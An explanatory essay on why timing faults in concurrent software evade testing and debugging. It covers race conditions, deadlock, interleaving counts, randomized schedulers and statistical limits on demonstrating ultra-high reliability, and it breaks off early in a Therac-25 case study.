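# Why complex concurrent software resists debugging, and whether good design does more for reliability than testing

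## Concurrent programs, timing faults and the case for designing reliability in

A concurrent program carries out several sequences of instructions during overlapping periods. Web servers, databases, browsers and operating systems work this way, partly to use several processors at once and partly so that one task can continue while another waits for a disk or a network. Concurrency also introduces faults that depend on timing. The same program, with the same input on the same machine, can run correctly for months and then fail because two events happened in the reverse of their usual order. Tests often miss these faults, and engineers often cannot reproduce them. Many engineers have concluded that reliability has to come from a program's design, and that debugging cannot add it afterwards.

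Timing faults are a minority of bugs. In *Notes on concurrency bugs*, the engineer Dan Luu reads the research literature as showing that most reported bugs have simple causes, even among those that destroy data or bring down a whole cluster of machines. Luu also reports spending more time on complex non-deterministic failures than on all other bugs combined, with single cases taking weeks or months. That is one person's experience, but it helps explain why a rare kind of fault gets so much attention.

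### Two threads and one counter

A thread is one sequence of instructions running at the same time as others in a program. A program's threads usually share memory, so each can read and change the same data. The operating system's scheduler decides which thread runs when, and it may stop one thread between any two instructions to let another run. A process is a running program with its own memory. An interleaving is one order in which the steps of concurrent threads or processes take place.

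Remzi and Andrea Arpaci-Dusseau (2021), in the textbook chapter *Concurrency*, explain the danger with a shared counter. Adding 1 to it takes one line of program text, but the processor needs three steps. It copies the counter from memory into a register, a small store private to the thread; it adds 1 there; and it copies the result back to memory. Suppose the counter stands at 50 and two threads each add 1. The result should be 52, and this schedule produces 51:

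| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 | Thread 1's register | Thread 2's register | Counter in memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads the counter | | 50 | | 50 |
| 2 | adds 1 | | 51 | | 50 |
| | *scheduler stops Thread 1 and runs Thread 2* | | | | |
| 3 | | reads the counter | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | | adds 1 | 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 5 | | writes the result | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| | *scheduler stops Thread 2 and resumes Thread 1* | | | | |
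| 6 | writes the result | | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Thread 2 reads 50 at step 3 because Thread 1 has not yet written back its result. At step 6 Thread 1 writes its own 51 over the 51 already there, so one of the two additions is lost without an error message. If the scheduler had let Thread 1 run for one more instruction before the switch, the answer would have been right.

When the Arpaci-Dusseaus had two threads each add 1 to a shared counter ten million times, the program sometimes printed the correct total of 20,000,000. Two other runs printed 19,345,221 and 19,221,041, so between 3 and 4 per cent of the additions had been lost. If each thread adds 1 only a hundred times, the first usually finishes before the second starts, and the program prints the correct 200 run after run. The fault is still there, but a tester who tried only the short version would have little reason to suspect it.

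The standard remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time; any other thread that tries to take it must wait. If both threads take the lock before reading the counter and release it after writing, Thread 2 can no longer access the counter between steps 2 and 6.

### The varieties of timing fault

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on the relative timing of events that the program does not control. The lost update is a race condition. It is also a data race, a narrower term for when different threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. This definition suits automatic tools because it refers only to accesses and synchronisation, not to what the programmer intended. For the same reason, it is an imperfect guide to correctness. Lu, Park and colleagues point out in *Learning from Mistakes* (2008) that some data races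 are harmless and that a program without data races can still have concurrency bugs. For example, suppose each thread updating the counter takes the lock to read, releases it, adds 1, and takes the lock again to write. Every access is now synchronised, but the schedule in the table still loses an update.

Lu and colleagues therefore classify faults by which of the programmer's intentions the code fails to enforce. In an atomicity violation, the programmer meant several steps to be indivisible, but another thread interrupts them. The Arpaci-Dusseaus' *Common Concurrency Problems* (2019) gives an example from the database MySQL. One thread checks that a piece of text exists and then prints it; if a second thread removes the reference to the text between those steps, the program crashes. In an order violation, the programmer assumed that A always happens before B, but the code doesn't ensure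 it. Their example is from the Mozilla browser, where one thread started a second and stored a reference to it in a shared variable. The new thread could read that variable before the reference was stored. A lock around the shared data fixes the MySQL fault but would not fix the Mozilla one, because a lock stops two threads from using the data at the same time without determining which goes first. The new thread has to wait for a signal that the variable is ready.

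Locks can also cause deadlock, a state in which threads wait for each other in a circle and none can continue. For example, Thread 1 holds lock A and waits for B, while Thread 2 holds B and waits for A. Deadlock requires four conditions at once: threads have exclusive control of the locks they take, they keep one lock while waiting for another, nothing can take a lock away from them by force, and the waiting forms a circle. Preventing any one of these conditions makes deadlock impossible. It is usually most practical to prevent the circle by requiring all code to take A before B.

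That rule is hard to keep in a large program, as an example in *Common Concurrency Problems* shows. Java's AddAll routine copies the contents of one list into another and, for safety, locks both lists in an arbitrary order. If one thread adds list 2 to list 1 while another adds list 1 to list 2, the two can deadlock, even though the calling code contains no locks. Hiding internal detail is standard advice for good design, but here it hides the locks that callers need to know about to avoid deadlock.

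Lock contention occurs when many threads wait for the same lock, which slows or stops work without corrupting data. It can also make a program fail. Luu describes a watchdog thread in MySQL that deliberately crashed the program when another thread had waited too long for a lock. Under a heavier load than expected, waits could exceed the limit even without a deadlock, causing the watchdog to crash the database.

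Any of these can be a latent defect, a fault that is present in running software but has not yet been triggered. Whether it is triggered depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs, loads, hardware and timings that a system encounters in use. A test needs both the right input and the right interleaving to trigger it, as Lu and colleagues stress, and the number of interleavings grows exponentially with program size.

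### Why the fault disappears when someone looks

To find out why the counter is wrong, a programmer might add a print statement between the read and the write, or halt Thread 1 there in a debugger. Either changes the timing. Printing takes far longer than the three instructions being examined, and output routines commonly use their own lock, which can make the threads take turns. The unlucky interleaving may become more frequent or stop happening. Engineers call this the probe effect. *Finding and Reproducing Heisenbugs in Concurrent Programs* (Musuvathi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2008) reports that small changes such as added debugging statements sometimes drastically reduce the likelihood of the erroneous interleaving. An attempted repair can mislead a programmer in the same way if it only shifts the timing, making the symptom disappear without removing the fault.

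A Heisenbug is a fault that disappears or changes when someone tries to observe or reproduce it. The usual source for the term is Jim Gray's *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), a report on failures of the fault-tolerant computers made by his employer, Tandem. Gray took the name from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle and treated the phenomenon as already well known to systems programmers. Its opposite was the Bohrbug, which is solid like the Bohr atom, fails the same way every time, and is easy to find with ordinary techniques.

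Gray's working test for a transient fault was whether the failed operation succeeded on a second try. He examined error logs from several dozen systems for one program, the spooler, built from processes that stopped as soon as they detected a fault and left a twin to retry the work. The twin also failed in only one of 132 software faults. This result comes from a single program from one manufacturer, and the log could hold only faults that the program's own checks had caught. The other 131 faults were not necessarily race conditions, because Gray's explanation for faults that vanish on retry also covers full storage, overflowing counters and temporary hardware trouble. The figure supports his explanation that reviews, tests and months of use remove the repeatable faults, so those that remain in production software are mostly ones that vanish on retry.

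### Four kinds of remedy

Testing means running a program and comparing what it does with what it should do. A test of the counter might run it a thousand times and check for any total other than the expected one. Debugging means finding the cause of a wrong total and fixing it. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program or design satisfies a written specification. For example, it could prove that two additions raise the counter by 2 under every interleaving the scheduler could choose. Model checking, a related technique, automatically searches a design's reachable states, within set limits, for a violation of a stated property.

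Design here means decisions about structure, specification, shared state and containment, as opposed to finding and repairing faults in finished code. For example, a designer could remove the shared counter by giving each of the two threads a private count and having one thread add up the totals after both have finished. The threads then need no lock while counting, and the schedule in the table cannot occur. Some faults will still remain in the software, and containment limits the harm they do, for instance with an interlock, an independent mechanism that blocks a dangerous action whatever the main software does.

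### Dijkstra, Hoare and the argument for design

The best-known statement against relying on tests comes from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of them and may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about p<sup>N</sup>. If a thousand components are each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the whole has about a 37 per cent chance of being correct, assuming that the faults are independent.

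Dijkstra's slogan that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence is broader than his argument for it. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, notes that trying every input does prove a function correct if the set of inputs is small and finite, and that Dijkstra knew this. Dijkstra was criticizing testing that treats the program as a sealed box. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he allowed that someone who studies the program's internal structure can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must, and so needs far fewer tests. Alan Perlis made a similar point in defense of testing at the 1969 NATO conference in Rome, recorded in *Software Engineering Techniques* (Buxton and Randell, 1970). He thought that much program complexity was spurious and that a number of properly studied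 test cases would exhaust the problem, though the right ones were hard to isolate. Both men thought the value of a test depended on the program's structure, but they disagreed about whether well-chosen cases could replace a proof.

In his 1972 Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra argued that programmers should avoid introducing bugs instead of spending their time removing them, and should let the program and its correctness proof "grow hand in hand". He considered timing, specifically interrupts that arrive at irreproducible moments, a minor cause of the trouble with software. He mainly blamed the growth in the power of machines and in what people asked of them. He also predicted that well before the end of the 1970s, programmers would be able to build the most demanding systems of 1972 virtually free of bugs, with a few per cent of the labour. This did not come true. In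 1985 Gray still guessed that one bug per thousand lines remained after design reviews, quality assurance and beta testing, which meant several thousand bugs in Tandem's own software.

In his Turing lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1980) drew on failure to argue for simple design. He had led an operating software project at Elliott Brothers that the company abandoned after more than thirty man-years of work. Soon afterwards he watched a committee choose an ambitious successor to the programming language ALGOL 60 over a simpler draft. He concluded that a designer can make software "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies", and that the simple way is far harder. Discussing another overcomplicated language, he said that reliability requires "the pursuit of the utmost simplicity".

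Hoare's recollections are expert testimony, mostly about languages and compilers, and they don't compare simple and complicated systems of the same kind. Their one concrete example of what design can do is his ALGOL compiler, which made every running program check that each reference to a list of values fell inside the list. When he later offered to let customers switch the checks off for speed, they unanimously refused because they knew how often such errors occurred in production. He also devoted his later research to parallel programming because he was puzzled about why operating systems were so much harder to build than compilers.

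Gray also relied on design, but he wanted systems to survive faults, whereas Dijkstra and Hoare wanted to prevent them. He saw little hope of removing every bug, so he recommended dividing software into processes that share no memory, stop at the first sign of error and hand over to a backup. Two processors executing the same instructions in lockstep give no protection against a Heisenbug, because both hit it at the same moment, but a backup that restarts from a clean state usually avoids it.

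The argument as engineers now repeat it combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. One is that testing misses the rare faults that matter. Dijkstra's arithmetic shows only the weaker claim that tests cannot cover everything. The faults that do serious harm might have simple triggers that ordinary tests could reach, or a tool might steer the scheduler into the bad interleavings instead of relying on chance. Records of real failures and trials of such tools can show how far each possibility holds.

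Another claim is that repairing faults after the software has been built is unreliable. This is plausible because a programmer who cannot reproduce a fault cannot directly confirm that it is gone. How often repairs fail or add new faults has to be measured.

The last claim, that better design prevents or contains such faults, is the hardest to test. Companies rarely build the same large system twice, once carefully and once not, and a team that proves its code correct may also differ from other teams in skill, budget and patience. A proof also covers only what its specification mentions. If the counter's specification requires the right total but doesn't limit how long a thread may wait for the lock, a verified program can still stall under load.

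## What mathematics says about testing for rare failures

Dijkstra's multiplier had 2<sup>54</sup> possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try. A concurrent program also has a set of possible interleavings for each input, and a single run exercises only one of them.

### Counting the interleavings

Suppose n threads each execute k steps. If the nk steps could come in any order, there would be (nk)! sequences. But each thread's steps must stay in order, which allows only one of their k! arrangements. Dividing by k! once for each thread leaves (nk)!/(k!)<sup>n</sup> interleavings. *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs* (Musuvathi and Qadeer, 2007) gives this as the largest possible number of executions and notes that it grows exponentially in both n and k. The growth in k matters more, because a program may have few threads but each one takes a great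 many steps.

Two threads of 10 steps each have 184,756 possible interleavings. Two threads of 50 steps each have about 10<sup>29</sup>, and a machine that tried a billion every second would need about three trillion years to try them all.

The two threads that add 1 to a shared counter take three steps each, which gives 20 interleavings. Only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts produce the right total, and the other 18 lose an update. Yet in the Arpaci-Dusseaus' long runs only 3 to 4 per cent of the additions went missing, because threads usually run for long stretches without interference at the critical moment. A tester can't learn how often each interleaving occurs from the formula, which only counts them.

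Counting interleavings also overstates the testing needed, since many have the same effect. Each thread adds 1 in its own register, so the timing of that step doesn't matter. The remaining four steps, two reads and two writes, have six possible orders. Swapping two neighbouring reads changes nothing, which reduces the six to four. Computer scientists call executions that differ only by such swaps Mazurkiewicz equivalent. A coarser rule, reads-from equivalence, also merges two executions if each read takes its value from the same write in both. In all the orders that lose an update, both threads read the original 50, and it doesn't matter which of them writes 51 last. That leaves three cases (Thread 1 goes first, Thread 2 goes first, or an update is lost), so three well-chosen runs would cover all 20 interleavings.

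How much this saves depends on the program. Zhang, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Advantage of Coarser DPOR*, describe two extremes. If ten threads each write to a variable that no thread reads, there are 10!, or 3,628,800, Mazurkiewicz classes but only one reads-from class. If ten threads each insert an item into a shared list under a lock, there are 3,628,800 classes under either rule, because each thread reads what the previous one left at the head of the list. Zhang and colleagues also prove that counting reads-from classes is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. A tester can estimate the number of distinct cases by sampling, but cannot in general expect to calculate it before starting.

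Limiting preemptions saves more. A preemption occurs when the scheduler stops a thread that could have continued. Musuvathi and Qadeer prove that the number of executions with c preemptions is at most

C(nk, c) × (nb + c)!

where C(nk, c) is the number of ways to choose c places out of nk, and b is the number of steps at which a thread may have to give up the processor anyway, counting its termination as one. The preemptions cut the execution into at most nb + c uninterrupted stretches, and the factorial counts the ways to arrange them. For two threads of 50 steps that never wait for each other, b is 1. With two preemptions the limit is 4,950 × 24, or 118,800, compared with 10<sup>29</sup> interleavings in all. A computer can run that many short tests in a day or so.

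The saving is useful only if real bugs need few preemptions or few ordering constraints. Most known bugs do. Lu and colleagues studied 105 bugs and found that they could guarantee the failure in 92 per cent of them by enforcing a particular order among at most four memory accesses. Their sample contains only bugs that somebody had found and diagnosed, so simpler bugs may be overrepresented.

### Behaviours that no interleaving shows

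All of this assumes that each read returns the latest value written to that location in one overall sequence of steps. This assumption is called sequential consistency, and ordinary processors and compilers break it for speed. A processor may hold a write in a private buffer and go on to the next instruction before other processors can see the new value. A compiler may reorder instructions. A memory model defines which results a processor or language permits, and a weak memory model permits some results that no interleaving could produce.

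Two variables, x and y, both start at 0. Thread 1 writes 1 to x and then reads y. Thread 2 writes 1 to y and then reads x. The last step of any interleaving must be a read, and by then both writes have happened, so at least one thread reads 1. But on the processors in most PCs, both threads can read 0, because each write may still be in a buffer when the other thread reads.

Zhang and colleagues give a test that distinguishes the two situations. In it, an arrow runs from each event to any event that must come after it: from a thread's earlier steps to its later ones, from a write to a read that returns its value, from one write to the next write to the same location, and from a read to any later write whose value it missed. An execution is sequentially consistent exactly when the arrows contain no loop. If both threads read 0, the arrows form a loop. They run from Thread 1's write of x to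 its read of y, then to Thread 2's write of y, which that read missed, then to Thread 2's read of x, and finally back to Thread 1's write of x, which Thread 2's read missed.

A tool could therefore run all six interleavings of this program, find no failure, and still miss one that happens on real hardware. Under sequential consistency, the number of interleavings overstates the number of distinct behaviours, but a weak memory model can allow behaviours that no interleaving produces.

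### A scheduler with a guaranteed chance of success

In *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010) turned the observation that bugs need few constraints into a theorem. They define the depth of a concurrency bug as the smallest number of ordering constraints sufficient to produce it, whatever order the remaining steps take. The Mozilla fault described earlier has depth 1, because it needs only the new thread to read a variable before the old thread has set it. The MySQL fault has depth 2, because the second thread must remove the text after the first thread checks it but before the first thread prints it. A deadlock between two threads and two locks also has depth 2, as does the lost update, in which each thread must read the counter before the other writes it.

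Choosing a thread at random for every step works badly even at depth 1. Suppose a failure occurs only if Thread 1 completes 52 steps before Thread 2 takes its first. A scheduler that flips a coin at each step has to choose Thread 1 52 times in a row, and the chance of that is about 1 in 4.5 quadrillion. Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler makes far fewer random choices:

1. It gives each of the n threads a random priority.
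2. It picks d − 1 steps at random from the k steps of the whole run, where d is the depth of bug it is looking for. (Here k counts the steps of all threads together, whereas in the interleaving formula it was the number per thread.)
3. It always runs the highest-priority thread that is able to run. When the run reaches one of the chosen steps, the scheduler drops the current thread below every thread that still has its original priority.

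In the 52-step example this scheduler succeeds whenever Thread 1 happens to get the higher priority, which is half the time.

For a bug of depth 1 to occur, some event A must happen before some event B. Giving B's thread the lowest priority of all is enough to ensure this, since it then runs only when every other thread has finished or is waiting. The chance that B's thread has the lowest priority is 1/n. A priority lower than that of A's thread would not always be enough, because A's thread might be waiting for a lock held by a third thread with a still lower priority, and B's thread would then run first.

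Each further constraint requires a thread to pause at a particular step. One of the d − 1 random change points is assigned to each pause, and it falls on the right step with a probability of 1/k. The choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

P(finding the bug in one run) ≥ 1/n × (1/k)<sup>d−1</sup> = 1/(n k<sup>d−1</sup>)

The full proof uses a hypothetical second scheduler that is given the constraints and lowers a thread's priority exactly when its next step has to wait. If the random choices match the ones the second scheduler needs, both schedulers produce the same failing run. The chance of a match is at least the product above.

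For the counter, with two threads, six steps and depth 2, the theorem guarantees at least a 1/12 chance of finding the bug in each run. The true chance is 1/3. Whichever thread starts, a change point after its first or second step loses the update, so two of the six positions work. Burckhardt and colleagues point out that a bug can often arise in several ways, and the chances add up. They also show that the bound is tight, meaning that for some programs the chance is no higher than the guarantee.

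With 10 threads and 10,000 steps (k), the guaranteed minimum chance of finding a bug of depth 2 is 1 in 100,000 per run. About 300,000 runs give a 95 per cent chance of finding it, which takes three and a half days at one run a second. For a bug of depth 3, the guaranteed chance per run falls to 1 in a billion, and the same confidence needs three billion runs, or about 95 years on one machine. A thousand machines could finish in five weeks. The scheduler can also reduce k by placing change points only at operations that threads use to communicate. If that cut k from 10,000 to 1,000, the guaranteed chance at depth 3 would improve a hundredfold.

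The theorem also puts an upper limit on the chance that a clean test result missed a bug. Suppose a million runs of this program find nothing. If the scheduler was set to find bugs of depth 2, the chance that it missed one is below 1 in 20,000. If it was set for depth 3, the guarantee allows a chance of a miss as high as 99.9 per cent. Both figures apply only to the inputs tested, and only if the program contains a check that detects the failure.

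Researchers have since proposed other ways to sample schedules. *Fray* (2025), a paper on a testing platform for Java programs, describes two of these, partial-order sampling and the selectively uniform random walk, as successors. Weak memory needs a new definition of depth. According to *Dynamic Robustness Verification Against Weak Memory (Extended Version)* (2025), Gao and others proposed in 2023 to define it by counting the reads in which one thread receives a value written by another. Their sampling method can't produce some executions that weak memory allows, namely those in which program order, reads-from links and the order of writes form a loop.

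### What a failure-free record can establish

The scheduler's guarantee applies to a particular kind of fault in a program the tester controls. Someone deciding whether to trust a whole system often has only its record, such as T hours of operation without a failure.

Assume that failures arrive at random at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of no failure in T hours is then e<sup>−λT</sup>. If λ were large, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of λ at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

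e<sup>−λT</sup> = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

Engineers and statisticians call this the rule of three. If the failure rate were higher than 3/T, the chance of seeing no failures in time T would be less than one in twenty. This does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/T.

Three million failure-free hours give an upper bound of one failure per million hours. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that the XA/21 alarm system had run for more than three million hours before a race condition silenced it in the 2003 blackout. For one site, a failure per million hours means one in about 114 years. A hundred sites running all year accumulate 876,000 hours, so at that rate they would average 0.88 failures a year, and the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 58 per cent. Even with this excellent record, a supplier could not rule out an average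 of nearly one failure a year across the hundred sites.

The rule also shows how long a test has to last:

| Failure rate to be shown, with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | One copy running continuously | 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
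| 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is realistic, because civil aviation requires failure probabilities below 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour for some safety-critical equipment. A single failure during the test would require a longer test. So would a repair, because the hours before it were spent testing a different program.

### Two papers from 1993

Two papers applied this to software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a program that handles K inputs per hour and fails on each with a small constant probability p. Its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>Kt</sup>, which is very close to 1 − e<sup>−Ktp</sup>. The constant-rate model therefore describes software reasonably well,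 with the randomness coming from the inputs. This holds even though software doesn't wear out and a given input in a given state always has the same result.

Their main example is a requirement of at most one failure in a billion 10-hour missions. The average time to failure is then 10<sup>10</sup> hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait is 114 years. These figures differ from those in the table because the requirement is ten times stricter than 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour, and because waiting on average for one failure gives weaker evidence than the 95 per cent bound.

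The paper examines two ways around the problem. One is to track how reliability improves as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. In an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input with one bug removed to 0.0008 with six removed. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to these figures and made the generous assumption that it would hold indefinitely. The program would then meet the requirement after programmers had removed 23 bugs, but the later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the experiment's six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

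The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately, all three versions run, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million executions and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 10<sup>12</sup> executions. At one execution a second, that is about 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour, a rate far too low to confirm by testing the system directly. If the failures are not independent, the versions could fail together as often as once in a hundred hours.

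It is doubtful that separately written versions of a program fail independently, because different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written, ran them on a million inputs, and found far more coinciding failures than independence predicts. Those programs failed often enough for an experiment to show this. Butler and Finelli note that in a more reliable system, versions might fail together once in ten million hours. That is a thousand times as often as independence would imply, yet a hundred years of testing would probably show no coinciding failure.

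They make an exception for systems that receive few inputs and can be tested quickly, because the amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs the system handles in use. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 months instead of a million years. A flight control system handles ten or more inputs every second, so it gets no such benefit.

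Their conclusion also limits the case for design, because claims of very high reliability are as hard to check by experiment when they rest on a design method as when they rest on testing. Experiments can compare redundancy with formal verification for systems of low or moderate reliability, but they cannot show which of them, if either, produces software that fails less than once in ten million hours.

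Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, reached a similar result by a different route. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence arrives. Suppose the observer begins with no idea and treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After t<sub>0</sub> hours without failure, the belief about λ follows the curve t<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−λt<sub>0</sub></sup>. Averaging the survival probability e<sup>−λt</sup> over that belief gives the probability of surviving a further t hours:

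R(t) = t<sub>0</sub>/(t<sub>0</sub> + t)

When t equals t<sub>0</sub>, the answer is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand, and establishing an even chance of a billion hours takes a billion hours of evidence. For the record of three million hours, the formula gives a hundred sites a 77 per cent chance of getting through the next year without a failure. The 23 per cent chance of failure is lower than the 58 per cent calculated earlier because the earlier calculation used the worst failure rate within the bound, while this one averages over all rates.

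Few engineers start with no idea, so Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much prior confidence could make up for a short test. They describe the prior belief by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. The formula then becomes

R(t) = ((b + t<sub>0</sub>)/(b + t<sub>0</sub> + t))<sup>a</sup>

Suppose the target is an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and there is only time to test the system for a thousand. One prior belief that reaches the target has a = 0.11 and b = 837. But an observer with that belief already gave the system a 46 per cent chance of lasting a million hours before the test, and the thousand hours of testing raised it only to 50 per cent. The other prior beliefs that reach the target have the same defect, so nearly all the confidence has to come from somewhere other than the test.

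Littlewood and Strigini also explain why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. Programmers tend to find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so each takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less. In data from large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

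### Can other evidence shorten the test?

The most important reply to the two papers is to accept their arithmetic and look for better grounds for prior confidence. A good record on similar projects justifies less confidence than one might expect. If an organisation has met its reliability target in all n of its previous projects, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success in the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92 per cent after ten successes. This assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody verified the earlier successes, but verifying very low failure rates is the problem the two papers raised.

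Proof offers a different kind of evidence, about whether the software contains any faults at all. Suppose that proofs and reviews justify a 90 per cent belief that a program has no fault that could cause a failure, and that the program then runs for T hours without failing. The chance of a failure in the next T hours is at most 2.6 per cent, compared with one half under the assumption of ignorance. This limit holds whatever failure rate the program would have if it were faulty, because a faulty program that fails often would probably have failed already, and one that fails rarely will probably survive the next T hours too.

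This large improvement depends entirely on the 90 per cent figure. A proof can be wrong, as can the software that checks it. The proof also applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but they knew of none for which it yet did. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they agreed that verification tools had improved but complained that nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such records, it is hard to justify choosing 90 per cent over 99 or 60. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how to check such assessments.

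Cheaper computing has also extended what testing can show. A protection system that acts only when something goes wrong has a target for failures per demand, and the rule of three applies to demands as it does to hours. Showing a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is feasible. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast simulation makes very long tests possible. The remaining doubts are about the software that feeds in the test cases and the oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each answer is right. If the oracle misses one kind of wrong answer, running more tests will not reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the hard numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them, because the limit for a few lines of code in a reactor protection system is not the same as the limit for a nationwide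 air traffic system. Meanwhile, reliability requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor needed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for Sizewell B twenty years before.

Rob Ashmore, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, he argues, and a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. Standards also differ. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes guidance that offers no advice on reliability prediction models because their results do not warrant enough confidence. It contrasts this with IEC 61508, an industrial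 safety standard that recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but states that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

It may be better not to need such reliability from software. Bishop raises that question in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* Littlewood and Strigini had already suggested designing the surrounding system so that a software failure is survivable. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which a safety case may never assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so separate protection has to provide any further reliability. This is an argument for design that does not depend on nearly perfect code. Testers can check a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands.

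Confidence in the stronger claims has not grown since. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that the intensive and expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

### The operational profile

Every bound on a failure rate in this section assumes that the tests are drawn from the operational profile, so that the test hours are a fair sample of the hours in use. Littlewood and Strigini set aside any doubts about this to do their calculation. If the assumption fails, the error can be much larger than the statistical uncertainty.

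Suppose the maker of an alarm system runs it in a laboratory for three million hours without a failure, under every condition the engineers thought of, but they did not think of a storm that sets off thousands of alarms at once. Each site has one hour of such a storm a year, and the system fails in one storm out of ten. A hundred sites therefore have ten failures a year, while the upper bound calculated from the rule of three was 0.88. If the laboratory continues to 30 million hours without a failure, the bound falls to 0.088 failures a year, but the sites still have ten. More testing of the same kind makes the maker more confident but provides no information about storms.

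Hours of real use are better evidence. Three million of them, spread over a hundred sites, would include about 340 storms, and the system could hardly have survived them all. But the formula treats the hours as independent, which is wrong for events that affect every site at once. For such events, the record amounts to three and a half years of experience, the time a hundred sites take to accumulate three million hours. If a certain kind of regional emergency affects all the sites and comes once in twenty years, there is only about a 16 per cent chance that the record contains one.

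A record also loses value when the conditions change. For timing faults, even a slight change can matter, because a faster disk, a busier network or a second processor alters which interleavings are likely, even if the program stays the same. The program's internal state matters too, so a test that restarts the program every hour gives no evidence about its behaviour after a month of continuous running. Butler and Finelli note that if the failure probability varies during a mission, testers have to sample each stage, which takes longer still.

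Burckhardt and colleagues' scheduler avoids part of this problem. Its guarantee holds for any bug of the stated depth, however rarely the failing interleaving occurs in ordinary use, so testers don't need to know how likely each interleaving is. They still need to supply inputs that can trigger the bug. If no test includes a storm of alarms, for example, the scheduler can't expose a fault that only a storm triggers, however many schedules it tries.

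## Three early investigations: Therac-25, the 2003 blackout alarm and the Ptolemy deadlock

Testers can overlook a condition as ordinary as fast typing. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files. Most of what they could establish about the software concerns two accidents in Tyler, Texas.

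### The editing fault at Tyler

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the electrons at a target. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times as much beam current, because the filter that evened out the X-rays also absorbed most of them. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path, either magnets to spread the electrons or the target and filter for X-rays. A beam set for X-rays was therefore dangerous unless the turntable was in the X-ray position. Manufacturers had traditionally guarded against this with electromechanical interlocks, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

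One programmer wrote the Therac-25 software over several years. Its concurrent tasks passed information to each other through shared variables. Leveson and Turner found no real synchronisation between the tasks. Testing a variable and setting it were separate operations, so another task could run between them.

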